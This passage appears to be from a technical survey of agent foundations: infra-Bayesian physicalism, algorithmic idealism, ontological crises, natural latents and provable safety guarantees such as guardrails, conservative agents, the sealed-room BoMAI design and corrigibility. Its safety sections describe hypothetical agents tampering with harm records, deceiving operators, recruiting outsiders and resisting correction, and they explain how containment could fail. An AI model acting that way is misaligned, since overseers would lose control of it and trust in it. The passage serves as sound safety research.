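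Kosoy and Appel designed the theory partly to stop simulators from gaining weight by offering the agent data that are easier to locate. They proved basic properties of the bridge transform, but did not prove that the agent learns faster than one that uses bridge rules. The theory may also have moved some of the difficulty into the hypotheses, which now have to connect physical states to the outputs of programs.

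#### Why exact probabilities do not work

The theory uses the sets of probabilities from infra-Bayesianism because exact probabilities would make the bridge transform useless. Suppose the lamp has nothing to do with the program, and the agent gives the output 1 a probability of exactly 70 per cent. To test whether the universe must be running the program, we ask whether every 0 could have been a 1 while the lamp stayed the same. That change would raise the probability of 1 to 100 per cent, which contradicts the hypothesis, so the program counts as running even though nothing in the universe depends on it. The same would happen with almost every other program.

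If the hypothesis allows every probability from 0 to 100 per cent, it is compatible with either output, and the universe need not be running the program. The agent must leave the output of its own code open in the same way. If it assigned exact probabilities to its own choices, most of the policies it wanted to compare would contradict its beliefs, much as in the five-and-ten problem.

#### The monotonicity principle

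In the original version, the bridge transform always allows that the universe may run more programs than its physical state requires. Even if the lamp has nothing to do with the program, the program might be running. The agent judges each plan by its worst case, so if it wanted to prevent some program from running, it would have to assume that the program was running whatever the agent did.

The original theory therefore suits only agents for which running more programs never makes things worse, a condition Kosoy and Appel call the monotonicity principle. Suppose an agent cares about only two possible experiences, being in a red room and being in a green room. It may prefer either room to the other, but it has to rank having both experiences at least as high as anything else and having neither at the bottom, even if the red room is a torture chamber.

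For an agent that cares only about its own experiences, death is then the worst possible outcome, and an extra copy of itself can never be bad. The destruction of the universe is the worst outcome for any agent of this kind. Yet people can easily imagine lives worse than no life at all. Kosoy considered this conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory, and thought every known way around it required some strange philosophical commitment.

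A later version removes the principle by changing the bridge transform to discard cases in which the universe runs programs that its physical state does not require. If the lamp has nothing to do with the program, the program is not running. An agent can then prefer that the universe run fewer programs, and its plans can affect whether that happens.

Neither version requires the laws of physics to give any observer a special position. Neither fixes in advance what physical states are made of, which also matters for an agent's goals. For simplicity, the basic definitions use finite sets of states. The more controversial assumption is that an agent is a program, and that everything it cares about depends on which programs the universe runs and what they output. Someone who thinks a simulated storm matters less than a real one would have to express the difference in terms of programs.

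### Starting from the observer

In *Algorithmic Idealism* (2026), the physicist Markus Müller starts with what an observer should expect to experience next, rather than a physical world, and tries to explain from this why there seems to be an external world.

The theory has two postulates. The first is that an observer at a given moment is an abstract pattern, its "self state", which contains everything relevant to its past and future. The second is that each possible next self state has the probability that a universal method of induction would assign it given the current one. In the simplest model, a self state is a string of bits that grows one bit at a time, with probabilities given by the Solomonoff prior M. The theory treats M as the fundamental law of nature, not as a description of anyone's beliefs.

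Solomonoff's theorem then implies that the theory agrees with ordinary physics in ordinary situations. For example, a camera might film Times Square and keep every recording. If physics gives computable probabilities for what the camera records, M's probabilities will come to agree with them as the recording gets longer.

This does not explain why an observer should find itself in an orderly world. Müller addressed this by proving a converse. If the bits follow M, then for any computable process μ, their chances will converge to those of μ with probability at least 2^(−K(μ)). For a process that takes 20 bits to describe, this bound is about one in a million. Once the chances have converged, the observer can treat the program for μ as an external world that produces its experiences. The bound is higher for worlds with shorter descriptions. The observations can still be complicated, just as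 a fair coin is simple to describe but a record of its tosses is not.

According to a footnote in the paper, the description of μ must cover the observer's place in the world as well as the world's laws. The bridge rule therefore still adds to the length of the description, but the added length has a different meaning. If Solomonoff's agent favours worlds in which its data are easy to locate, it may be wrong about which world it is in. In Müller's theory, the observer is not fundamentally in any world, so it cannot make this mistake. Observers are just more likely to experience worlds in which they are easy to locate.

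Müller uses this to answer a puzzle from cosmology. Some models of the universe predict huge numbers of Boltzmann brains, random clumps of matter that briefly match a human brain, including its memories. If there were 10^100 of these for every ordinary brain, a person might expect to be one and to see their surroundings dissolve at any moment. According to Müller, the person is a self state that all these brains share and is not located in any one of them. The person's next experience depends on the regularities in that state. Because the state includes a lifetime of memories of a stable planet, the person will most likely continue to experience one.

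Müller says the same about simulations. An observer should not expect the simulators to interfere, however many simulations there are, because induction extends the regularities of the past. But Christiano's argument does not depend only on the number of simulations. If a short program predicts both the past regularities and a later interference, M assigns the interference substantial weight, and in Müller's theory it would really be likely to happen. Müller acknowledges that his conclusion about simulations still needs a proof in a specific mathematical model.

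The theory also implies that two observers share a world only if each one's self state contains enough information to infer, by induction, the laws and surroundings that the other sees. Suppose you run a simulated world and place a giant pink rabbit next to the house of an inhabitant, Charlie. On your screen, Charlie looks astonished. But Charlie's self state contained nothing that pointed to a rabbit, so ordinary life probably continues from Charlie's point of view. Müller calls the astonished figure on the screen a "probabilistic changeling".

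The simplest model cannot represent forgetting, because its strings only grow. Müller calls this the erasure problem and has not yet solved it. The theory also does not explain choice. Self states follow one another at random, with no actions to compare, so the theory is an alternative to Solomonoff's account of prediction but not to AIXI. Only the person concerned could check some of its predictions. If doctors scanned a dying patient's brain and ran a simulation of it, the simulated patient would report having woken up whether or not the original patient had that experience.

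Müller's theory does not assume that space and time are discrete, and it is compatible with a quantum world. It predicts that the laws of nature will be simple and probabilistic, but not which laws they will be. However, its agreement with physics depends on a version of the physical Church–Turing thesis. If an experiment had uncomputable probabilities that M failed to match, Müller's proposed law of nature would be false, whereas Solomonoff's agent would only make bad predictions about that experiment.

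## Goals when the description of the world changes

An agent that wants to change the world has to find both its own observations and the things it values in a physical description of that world. Expected utility theory usually takes this for granted. It starts with a fixed set of states or outcomes and a function u that gives each one a number. An agent that learns better physics may replace the whole set, and u is not defined on the new states.

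Suppose designers want an agent to make as much diamond as possible. They know chemistry but not nuclear physics, so they describe the world as a collection of indivisible atoms and set u equal to the number of carbon atoms bound to exactly four other carbon atoms. Later the agent finds that a theory of quantum fields predicts its observations better. In that theory, a state of the world is a state of the fields, and atoms are not basic objects, so the agent has nothing to count. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of things and states an agent uses to describe the world and its goals.

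Chemists handled a similar change by identifying the carbon atom with a nucleus of six protons surrounded by electrons, and they went on talking about diamond as before. The diamond example comes from Arbital's online reference article *Ontology identification problem*, which calls this step "utility rebinding" and describes finding a formula for it as an open problem. De Blanc had already proposed a formula for very simple worlds.

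### De Blanc's method

De Blanc considers models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, and the model moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the action and the previous state. The new state determines the probabilities of the agent's sensor readings. A model therefore consists of a table Tˣ of transition probabilities for each action x, and a table A of sensor probabilities. The agent's actions and sensors stay the same when its model changes.

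Let 0 stand for the old model and 1 for the new one. De Blanc looks for a map φ that gives, for each new state s, a probability distribution over old states r. The utility of a new state is the average utility of the old states it might correspond to:

u₁(s) = Σᵣ φ(r ∣ s) × u₀(r)

Suppose φ matches a state of the quantum fields to an old state with 100 diamond atoms with probability 0.9, and to one with none with probability 0.1. The field state then has a utility of 90.

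Choosing φ also requires a map ψ in the other direction. The agent can predict the result of an action in the new model directly, or it can translate the starting state into old terms, use the old model, and translate the answer back. With good maps, the two predictions nearly agree. They should also agree when the agent starts from the old model, and translated states should give the right sensor readings. De Blanc adds up all the disagreements and chooses the maps with the lowest total:

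Σₓ [D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ)] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

D is relative entropy, the measure of difference between forecasts in Solomonoff's theorem, summed over all starting states.

De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares. A program started from random maps and kept making small improvements. It got stuck in several different places, but the best of ten runs gave a sensible answer:

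| New square | Matching old square | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) | 1 |

De Blanc remarks that translating a state into the other description and back nearly recovers it. This is true of the two ends of the new corridor, but the middle square comes back as itself only 28 per cent of the time. The error doesn't matter here because the agent's goal doesn't depend on the middle square. If the goal had been to stand on the old square 2, new square 2 would be worth 1 and new square 3 about 0.5, and it is harder to say whether those values are right or wrong.

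The method is far from usable for a goal about diamond. A hundred particles with two states each have about 10^30 joint states, and a one-carat diamond contains about 10^22 atoms. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and admits that it is impractical for large ontologies. In practice, he would have the designers specify a utility function for one ontology they understand and translate it to all the others before switching the agent on, which requires them to list those ontologies in advance.

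### When no map fits well

De Blanc's criterion always selects a pair of maps with the lowest total and has no threshold above which the agent should give up. A poor fit usually blurs the goal. In the extreme case, φ matches every new state to the same mixture of old states, so all new states have the same utility and the agent has no reason to prefer any act. In less extreme cases, some new states get a high utility because they happen to behave a little like the old diamond states, and the agent would pursue whatever those new states contain.

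A map from the new states to the old ones can also fit perfectly and still be wrong. Suppose a sealed box contains either diamond or glass, and the agent has no way to find out which. The two states give the same sensor readings and never change, so a map that swaps diamond and glass scores exactly as well as the correct one. De Blanc requires the method to ignore how the states are labelled, so it cannot use the word "diamond" to choose between the two maps.

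### Keeping the old terms

Paul Christiano objected that many agents would never face a crisis of this kind. De Blanc's agent switches from one ontology to another. But if designers write an agent's prior and its goal in the same ontology, the agent can never abandon that ontology, because every hypothesis it considers uses that ontology's terms. If the prior is rich enough, the agent will fit new data into those terms. Otherwise it will become more and more confused. In both cases u still applies without translation, although it may no longer correspond to what the designers wanted.

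Arbital gives the hypothetical example of a version of AIXI that tries to maximize the amount of diamond but considers only universes made of classical atoms. It runs experiments whose results no simple atomic theory can explain. The simplest remaining hypothesis is that an enormous computer, itself made of classical atoms, is simulating quantum physics and sending the results to the agent's camera. On this hypothesis, the diamonds the agent sees are simulated and contain no carbon atoms. The agent would therefore try to increase the amount of diamond in the universe outside the simulation, and it is hard to predict what it would do to our world in the attempt.

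Adding quantum worlds to the prior would not be enough. Suppose the agent gives them a probability q of 0.999999, but u has the same value k in all of them because they contain no indivisible carbon. Then

EU(a) = q × k + (1 − q) × EU(a in atomic worlds)

The first term is the same for every act, so the agent's choice depends only on the remaining one-in-a-million probability. The agent has learned the right physics but behaves exactly like one that considers only atomic worlds.

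To ask its designers what they meant, the agent would first have to find them, and if its goal system describes people as collections of atoms, it has the same problem. According to Arbital, the problem is also likely to arise well before an agent discovers new physics. A practical agent would think about wings when designing an aeroplane and about atoms when doing chemistry, and it might change how it represents diamond just to save computing time.

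### Valuing only a reward signal

AIXI does not have to translate its goal when its description of the world changes, because the goal refers only to its percepts. Its reward is still a number that arrives through the same channel, whatever it comes to believe about atoms or fields.

Nobody can tell AIXI to value diamond, because its hypotheses are arbitrary programs and designers know how to interpret only their output. One program may simulate atoms, another may simulate fields, and a third may predict the camera's pictures in a way that no human could follow. There is no general rule for working out the amount of diamond from all of them. Rewarding AIXI for pictures of diamonds would fail in the same way as rewarding it for pictures of smiling faces. De Blanc rejects this approach because a reward is only a proxy for the changes that designers want.

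Arbital considers a compromise in which only causal models are allowed as hypotheses. Designers could then define diamond as whatever causes certain pictures. This might fail if the best causal model were of a computer running some other program. The simulators in Christiano's argument about the Solomonoff prior could also exploit the definition by making themselves the most probable cause of the pictures.

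A commenter on the article thinks the diamond example is misleading because it tempts people to write a model of the world by hand. An agent that had learned from experience what "diamond" refers to could repeat that learning process after its model of physics changed. That seems right, but the process would have to pick out diamond itself rather than things people mistake for it, and the designers did not know how to specify that.

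### Preferences without complete worlds

A different response is to stop defining utility over complete states of the world. Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, criticizes a view he calls reductive utility, in which a world is a complete physical configuration of the universe and utility is a computable function of worlds. On this view, a utility function for diamond would have to locate the diamonds from a description of every particle or field.

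Demski prefers the Jeffrey–Bolker theory, in which the agent assigns utilities directly to propositions. "This box contains a diamond" can have a utility even if the agent does not know what diamonds are made of. The theory does not require complete worlds, because it may always be possible to add more detail to a proposition. Diamonds and quarks have equal standing, since the agent infers both from experience.

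When the agent learns about quantum fields, it adds propositions about them and keeps the old ones. Its old utilities still apply, so it has no crisis in de Blanc's sense. But the problem of translation becomes one of assigning probabilities that connect the old and new propositions, such as the probability that the box contains a diamond given a certain state of the fields.

The theory also leaves some of the new utilities open. Suppose the agent values a diamond in the box at 10, and then learns that a few diamonds consist of carbon-14, which has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon. If it thinks 1 per cent of diamonds are like this, the theory's averaging rule requires that

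10 = 0.99 × U(ordinary diamond) + 0.01 × U(carbon-14 diamond)

The agent can value ordinary diamond and carbon-14 diamond at 10 each, or it can value ordinary diamond at about 10.1 and carbon-14 diamond at 0. Its earlier preferences do not determine the choice.

Demski's other complaint is that reductive utility excludes some simple goals. Suppose pushing a button is worth 10, on any day, and never pushing it is worth −10. No program can calculate this utility from a complete history of the world, because if the button is never pushed, the program would keep looking forever. An agent that works with propositions only needs a probability that it will push the button eventually. Suppose it starts with probabilities of 1/2 for never, 1/4 for the first day, 1/8 for the second and so on. After three days without a push, the probability of an eventual push is 1/9 and the expected utility is about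 −7.8. Pushing the button now is worth 10, so the agent pushes it.

One reviewer of the essay was not persuaded that this works in general. If the button is pushed on day n only when a randomly chosen program halts after n steps, a computer can calculate the probability of any finite history, but not the probability that the button is ever pushed. The reviewer also thought the essay only hinted at how to handle changes in ontology. A full solution would have to specify the language of the propositions and how the agent revises their utilities, and prove that the resulting agent behaves well. The reviewer added that infra-Bayesian physicalism handles changing ontologies while keeping a utility function.

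### Concepts that survive translation

Even if the agent keeps its old concepts, it needs some assurance that the new physics can express them. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one agent can be sure that another agent's concepts determine its own. The other agent can be the same agent with a later theory.

Two agents, Alice and Bob, both predict two observations, X₁ and X₂. Each explains them with latent variables, which are quantities the agent does not observe directly. Suppose a stone is either diamond or glass, and X₁ and X₂ are detailed measurements of its two halves. Alice explains the measurements in terms of atoms, and her latent variable is the stone's material. Bob explains them in terms of quantum fields.

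| Condition | Who must meet it | What it means for the stone |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Both | Alice and Bob give the same probabilities to all possible measurements |
| Mediation | Both | Given an agent's latent variable, one half provides no further information about the other |
| Redundancy | Alice | Either half is enough to identify the material |

A natural latent is a latent variable that satisfies both mediation and redundancy. Under the theorem's assumptions of agreement and mediation, Alice can be certain that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, whichever one he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

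To see why naturalness is enough, suppose that Bob's latent variable did not determine the material and left a 50 per cent chance of diamond. By mediation, the two halves would then be independent, so half the time one would look like diamond and the other like glass. But by redundancy the halves always match, so Bob's variable must determine the material. For the converse, Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent variable, since X₁ trivially accounts for any connection between X₁ and X₂. Alice's concept must then be a function of X₁. Bob could equally use X₂, so her concept must be a function of X₁ and also a function of X₂, which is the redundancy condition.

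If the conditions hold, the field description of a stone determines whether it is diamond, and an agent that values diamond can keep valuing it. The theorem does not provide a way to find the function, and Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that finding it is hard. Many quantities are also not natural latents. An exact natural latent exists only if each of the two observations fixes the value of some shared quantity and the observations are otherwise independent. Some carbon films mix atoms that have four neighbours with atoms that have three. If the proportions vary from place to place, an agent cannot tell from one piece of the film how diamond-like another piece is, and the theorem offers no guarantee for that concept.

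Mediation is also a stronger assumption than it looks, because in quantum theory, measurements on two entangled particles remain correlated even given the complete quantum state of the pair. If Bob's latent variables were only quantum states, they would violate the mediation condition. To satisfy it, he would have to add another variable, such as which branch he is in.

### When the conditions hold only approximately

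Real concepts rarely meet the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits. If Bob's variable has a mediation error of ε₁ and Alice's has a redundancy error of at most ε₂, then someone who knows Bob's variable has at most

ε₁ + 2ε₂

bits of uncertainty left about Alice's. In their example, someone tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then tosses it another 1,000 times. The second batch almost always has the same majority, unless the coin is close to fair. The average uncertainty about the first majority, given the second batch, is 0.058 bits. By the theorem, the coin's bias determines the first majority to within about 0.12 bits, compared with a full bit for a fair toss.

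A looser definition of redundancy requires only that once the agent has seen one observation, the other adds nothing about the concept. In 2025, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* offered a proof that whenever a concept meets the looser definition, there is also one that meets the stricter definition with only somewhat larger errors, but the proof had a fatal flaw. In 2026 Lorell used AI models to produce a computer-checked proof in which the total error could be 1,771 times as large, and others soon reduced this factor to 96. Even with that factor, an error of 0.01 bits could still become 0.96 bits, almost total ignorance about a yes-or-no question. Numerical tests suggest that the best possible factor is about 2.

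The agreement condition is the most likely to fail when physics changes, because scientists usually adopt a new theory when its predictions differ from the old one's. Wentworth and Lorell can apply the theorem to the parts of the world where the old theory predicted correctly, but the theorem requires exact agreement there. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) shows how badly the theorem's conclusion can fail without it.

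Suppose a cable carries a million random bits. It either works perfectly, so the output equals the input, or is broken, so the output is unrelated noise. Alice assigns a probability of 2^(−50) to the cable being broken, and Bob assigns the same probability to it working. Alice's natural latent is the whole message, since it explains why the two ends match. Bob's is empty, because he expects the two ends to be unrelated. Each latent meets the conditions to within about a billionth of a bit, and the two agents' predictions are about 50 bits apart, which is tiny compared with a million. Yet Bob's latent contains none of the million bits in Alice's.

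It is debatable whether this is a defect. Fifty bits is less information than a short sentence contains, but a short sentence in a scientific paper can be a good reason to think about something in new terms. The essay also gives a partial repair, which limits how far apart the two agents' versions can be for one way of constructing latents, though the limit loosens as the number of observations grows.

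### Which changes in physics are harmless

A more detailed description of the world doesn't disrupt an agent's goals if every new state belongs to exactly one old state, because the agent can give each new state the utility of that old state. For ordinary diamond, the discovery that atoms have nuclei and electrons was this kind of change. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (Pärnpuu, 2016) distinguishes such simple reductions from cases where one thing can be made in several ways, and from cases where the old and new descriptions have no common measure.

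Finer detail becomes a problem when it reveals differences that the old goal ignored. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* counts any nucleus with six protons as carbon, including carbon-14, regardless of its neutrons. This is a decision about what to value, which the designers cannot derive from physics. The article compares it to the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person, which people cannot answer just by learning more about chimpanzee brains.

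An agent that wants diamonds to last faces a similar decision under relativity. If a diamond travels at 87 per cent of the speed of light for ten years by the agent's clock, only about five years pass for the diamond. An agent that measures how long diamonds last by the diamond's own time will avoid moving them quickly, while one that uses its own clock will be indifferent to their speed. In Newton's physics the two goals are the same. In quantum theory, the agent must also decide whether to weight the amount of diamond in each branch, as it should according to Wallace's theorem, or to care about how the diamond is distributed among the branches, as Price thought an agent might.

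The worst case is that the valued thing does not exist. LessWrong's *Ontological crisis* gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God, and whose goals may stop making sense. A goal about diamond could fail in the same way, depending on how much of the old theory the designers wrote into it. If they insisted on indivisible atoms, the new world contains no diamond, and every act has the same utility. If they meant the material that makes a stone hard and clear, they can keep the goal, because those properties show up in every part of the stone and any accurate theory has to account for them. A believer who wants to please God may have no such evidence, since a theory without God can predict the same observations.

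## Safety guarantees and the assumptions they inherit

Designers who cannot define exactly what an agent should value may still be able to prove that it will avoid certain kinds of harm. Researchers have proved several such theorems about idealized agents. The theorems allow for traps, where one mistake does permanent damage, but each relies on other assumptions about the world, such as that one of the agent's hypotheses is true or that a sealed room lets no information out.

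### Acting only when every plausible hypothesis agrees

Suppose an agent controls the traffic over an old bridge and must decide whether to let a heavy lorry cross. Its designers have capped the risk of a collapse at 5 per cent. The agent considers three hypotheses, which all make the same predictions about light lorries.

| Hypothesis | Probability | Chance that a heavy lorry causes a collapse |
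|---|---|---|
| The bridge is sound | 70% | 0.1% |
| The bridge is worn | 25% | 2% |
| A beam has a hidden crack | 5% | 60% |

The probability-weighted average risk is 0.07 + 0.5 + 3 = 3.57 per cent, so an agent that used the average would let the lorry cross. A more cautious agent blocks an act if any plausible hypothesis puts the risk above the limit, so it stops the lorry. This avoids a 60 per cent chance of disaster if the beam is cracked, but makes the lorry take another route needlessly if the bridge is sound.

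Now suppose the designers never thought of hidden cracks. The agent then has only the first two hypotheses, with probabilities of about 74 and 26 per cent. Under either one, the risk is at most 2 per cent, so even the cautious agent lets the lorry cross, although the true risk is still 60 per cent. Lowering the limit to 3 per cent would not change its decision. Light lorries could cross for years without giving the agent any evidence of its mistake.

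### A bound on the probability of harm

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) prove a theorem about a guardrail that applies this kind of caution. The guardrail is a program that checks each action an AI system proposes against a list of theories, each of which gives probabilities for the data and for harm. It rejects an action if the probability of harm is above a limit under any plausible theory.

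Misleading data could make the true theory look implausible, but the theorem limits the chance of this. The chance that the true theory's probability ever falls below a tenth of its starting value is at most one in ten, however long the system runs, because 1 divided by that probability does not rise on average as data arrive. Bengio and colleagues compare this inverse to a share price. If a share's price never rises on average, the chance that it ever reaches ten times its starting value is at most one in ten, since otherwise people could expect to profit by buying the share and waiting.

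In the bridge example, the cracked-beam theory starts with a probability of 5 per cent. If the theory is true, a guardrail that keeps every theory with a probability of at least 0.5 per cent has at least a 90 per cent chance of never dropping it. As long as the guardrail keeps the true theory, the highest risk estimate from the remaining theories is at least as high as the true risk.

The cutoff has to be lower if the true theory starts with a lower probability. Under a prior like Solomonoff's, a theory that takes 1,000 bits to describe starts with a probability of about 2^(−1000). A guardrail with a cutoff below that would keep a vast number of strange theories, some of which would predict disaster from almost any action.

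Bengio and colleagues saw a mild form of this in an experiment. An agent chose repeatedly among ten actions whose rewards depended on a hidden string of ten bits, and the game ended in an explosion if a reward was too high. With a very low limit on risk, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. With a high limit, it rejected few actions and explosions were common. A guardrail that knew the hidden string also allowed many explosions when the limit was 10 per cent per action, because risks close to that limit add up over 25 actions to a 93 per cent chance of an explosion.

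The guardrail in this experiment always had the right string among its 1,024 possibilities. If no theory on the list is true, the guarantee no longer applies. In that case, if the data are independent samples from a fixed source, the guardrail's belief settles on the theories that predict them best. But as the light lorries show, a theory can predict the data well and still be badly wrong about harm. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* points out that for a system used in open-ended situations, checking that the list contains a good enough theory means checking that the system's model of the world is adequate, which is the original safety problem.

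The guardrail also has to learn what counts as harm from data. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs, and another predicts when the system's records show harm. The two agree as long as the records are accurate. If an agent tampers with the records, the second theory predicts them better and gains probability, although the first describes what the designers care about. As a partial answer, Bengio and colleagues suggest that a guardrail with a low enough cutoff will probably keep both theories until the first act of tampering. If the first theory counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can block that act.

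All these results are about exact probabilities, which no practical system could calculate. A neural network could estimate them, but the agent might learn to find actions whose risk the network underestimates.

### An agent that respects precedent

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) builds similar caution into the agent itself. The agent keeps its most probable hypotheses about the world, enough to cover some fraction β of its total belief, such as 95 per cent. It evaluates each policy under whichever of these hypotheses is worst for that policy, then follows the policy that would earn the most reward. Because this discourages exploration, the agent sometimes lets a mentor, who may be a human, choose the action.

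The agent asks the mentor less and less often, and its reward eventually at least matches what the mentor would earn. For example, if the mentor chooses heads or tails with equal probability, and heads earns twice as much as tails, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time instead of simply copying the mentor.

The safety theorem concerns any event that has never happened before. The probability that the agent is ever the first to cause it, without the mentor choosing the action, is at most

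(1 − β) / (c × w)

Here w is the starting probability of the true world, and c times w is the starting probability of a second world that is exactly like the true one until the event happens, after which every reward is 0. Until the event happens, the two worlds predict the same data, so no evidence can make the second less probable relative to the first. If β is close enough to 1, the agent probably always keeps the second world on its list, and in that world causing the event is worth nothing. The agent therefore chooses something else or asks the mentor.

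Suppose w is 1/100 and c is 1/1,000. If the agent leaves out a hundred-millionth of its belief, the bound is 10^(−8)/10^(−5), or one in 1,000. The designers could make w larger by letting the mentor choose every action for a long time first, so that the true world is already fairly probable when the agent takes over.

Leike and Hutter used almost the same imaginary punishment to show how a bad prior could make AIXI repeat a useless policy forever. Here the punishment makes the agent safer, but it still discourages good actions as well as bad ones. The theorem applies to any new event that the agent's hypotheses have enough computing time and memory to detect, so designers do not have to define a catastrophe in advance. But an agent pessimistic enough to avoid a catastrophe might also avoid beneficial new events, such as the first cure for a disease.

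The proof requires the true world to be among the agent's hypotheses. If it is missing, the matching world with the punishment may be missing too, and the agent may have no reason to avoid a disastrous action. The mentor must also be competent, because the theorem does not cover events the mentor causes, or repetitions of them. If a mentor once pours a slow-acting poison into a river, with no immediate effect on the agent's reward, that sets a precedent, and the agent may do the same later.

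### An agent in a sealed room

A different approach is to make power over the outside world useless to the agent. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence). It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its messages and gives it rewards. Opening the door ends the episode, and any rewards still to come in that episode are 0. BoMAI tries to maximize only its reward for the current episode, and that reward is fixed before anything it does can affect the outside world.

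But BoMAI could hypothesize that its reward is what the computer's memory eventually contains, rather than what the operator types. If nobody has ever altered the memory, this hypothesis fits the data as well as the correct one. Acting on it, BoMAI might try to trick the operator into having someone alter the memory after the operator leaves the room.

Cohen and colleagues make such hypotheses less probable by penalizing the memory a hypothesis uses to predict events within an episode. Suppose each extra unit of memory halves a hypothesis's weight. A hypothesis that needs 100 extra units to track the outside world then starts out 2^100 times less probable than a similar one that ignores the outside world until the episode ends.

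As this penalty becomes more severe, the probability approaches 1 that, from some episode onwards, BoMAI's most probable hypothesis gives it no reason to influence the outside world. The proof assumes that every accurate hypothesis that does give it such a reason needs more memory than the true hypothesis. This is plausible but unproved. Cohen and colleagues offer preliminary evidence from programs that did well on ten standard control problems, where programs for larger problems tended to use more memory. The programs' layers ranged from 8 to 1,600 artificial neurons.

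The safety guarantee also depends on the room that isolates the operator. In the proposed design, the operator sits in a glass box surrounded by two layers of near-vacuum and two of concrete, with a metal cage to block radio signals. If the pressure in either vacuum rises, the computer's memory is erased and explosives destroy the whole structure. Cohen and colleagues assume that information can travel only through vibrations in matter, pieces of matter, light or gravitational waves. They also assume that the operator cannot start a nuclear reaction using only a human body and clothes. They consider whether someone outside could follow the operator's movements by detecting neutrinos, but a person blocks only about one neutrino every few years.

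If a signal could leave the room during an episode, BoMAI might gain by recruiting someone outside to pressure the operator. The proof also assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer, which is another way of assuming that the agent is separate from its environment.

Even if the room is perfect, the theorem does not guarantee that BoMAI is safe before it has learned enough, or that its advice is safe to follow. BoMAI earns its reward by convincing the operator, so it might propose a faulty reactor design that the operator then builds. Cohen and colleagues do not regard such deception as dangerous, because people could discover the fault and try again, but this holds only if the first mistake does no permanent harm.

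### An agent that accepts correction

AI researchers call an agent corrigible if it allows people to correct it or switch it off. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives an agent separate utility functions in a strict order of priority: deferring to people, preserving their access to the off switch, honesty, avoiding large side effects, and finally the agent's task. If the task can add at most 1 to the agent's utility and disobeying an instruction always subtracts 10, the agent can never gain by disobeying.

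Nayebi proves that an agent with several utility functions, ranked by priority, lets a person switch it off in a simple game where neither of them has complete information. For longer tasks, the probability of a violation is bounded if the agent learns each utility function with only a small error and plans almost optimally. For these guarantees to hold in the real world, the agent has to recognize instructions and the off switch, and its priorities have to stay in place. If an attacker can rewrite the agent, no program can determine in every case whether the new version will ever resist correction, because such a program would solve the halting problem. A program can still check whether the new version resists within a limited number of steps.

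### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more practical use of proofs. A guaranteed safe system has three parts besides the AI: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier. The verifier proves that the AI meets the specification in the modelled world, or puts a limit on the probability that it will not.

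Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone cannot guarantee that an AI system is safe. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day. Dalrymple and colleagues also compare AI to bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, whereas later bridges, based on better theory, failed at a rate below 0.4 per cent per decade.

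The model of the world can be more or less trustworthy. A neural network that predicts events in a way nobody can inspect is at the weak end. A set of hypotheses about causes and effects that experts have checked would be better, and a model with a proof that it correctly summarizes the fundamental laws of physics would be better still.

#### The model and the world

Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that such guarantees "will at best pertain only to severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. He gives the example of the vehicle that landed NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers had a guarantee that its software would run as designed, but nobody had proved that the vehicle would land safely, or even that a faulty transistor would not stop the software. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification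 is Overrated*, says the proposal only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches the world.

In the discussion of Dickson's post, one commenter asks how to prove that a program will never trigger an unknown bug in a database somewhere on the internet. Each message the program sends might be normal, so the proof would need to describe every system the program could affect and every way each could fail. Proving that a new piece of DNA is harmless would be harder, because biologists understand cells less well than programmers understand databases.

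Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, replies that physicists already have complete laws for everything in ordinary life, and that engineers can connect their own models to those laws. Another commenter doubts that engineers can do this, arguing that even an expert on quantum field theory who had never seen water freeze could not work out from the theory how water behaves under high pressure. Engineers use different approximations for glass fibres, fluids and electronics, and choose them partly by experiment.

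Both can be right, because laws may be complete even if nobody can calculate all their consequences. But a verifier needs those consequences, as well as facts that no law supplies. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge, for example, that whether a molecule is toxic depends on what human cells are like, which people have to discover by observation.

Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that verification also faces fundamental computational limits. In ongoing work, Young proves that even simplified ways for a system to verify the meaning of its own outputs are NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Omohundro answers a similar point about the halting problem by saying that engineers can design systems that are easy to verify and do not have to verify every possible program.

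#### Models that leave things open

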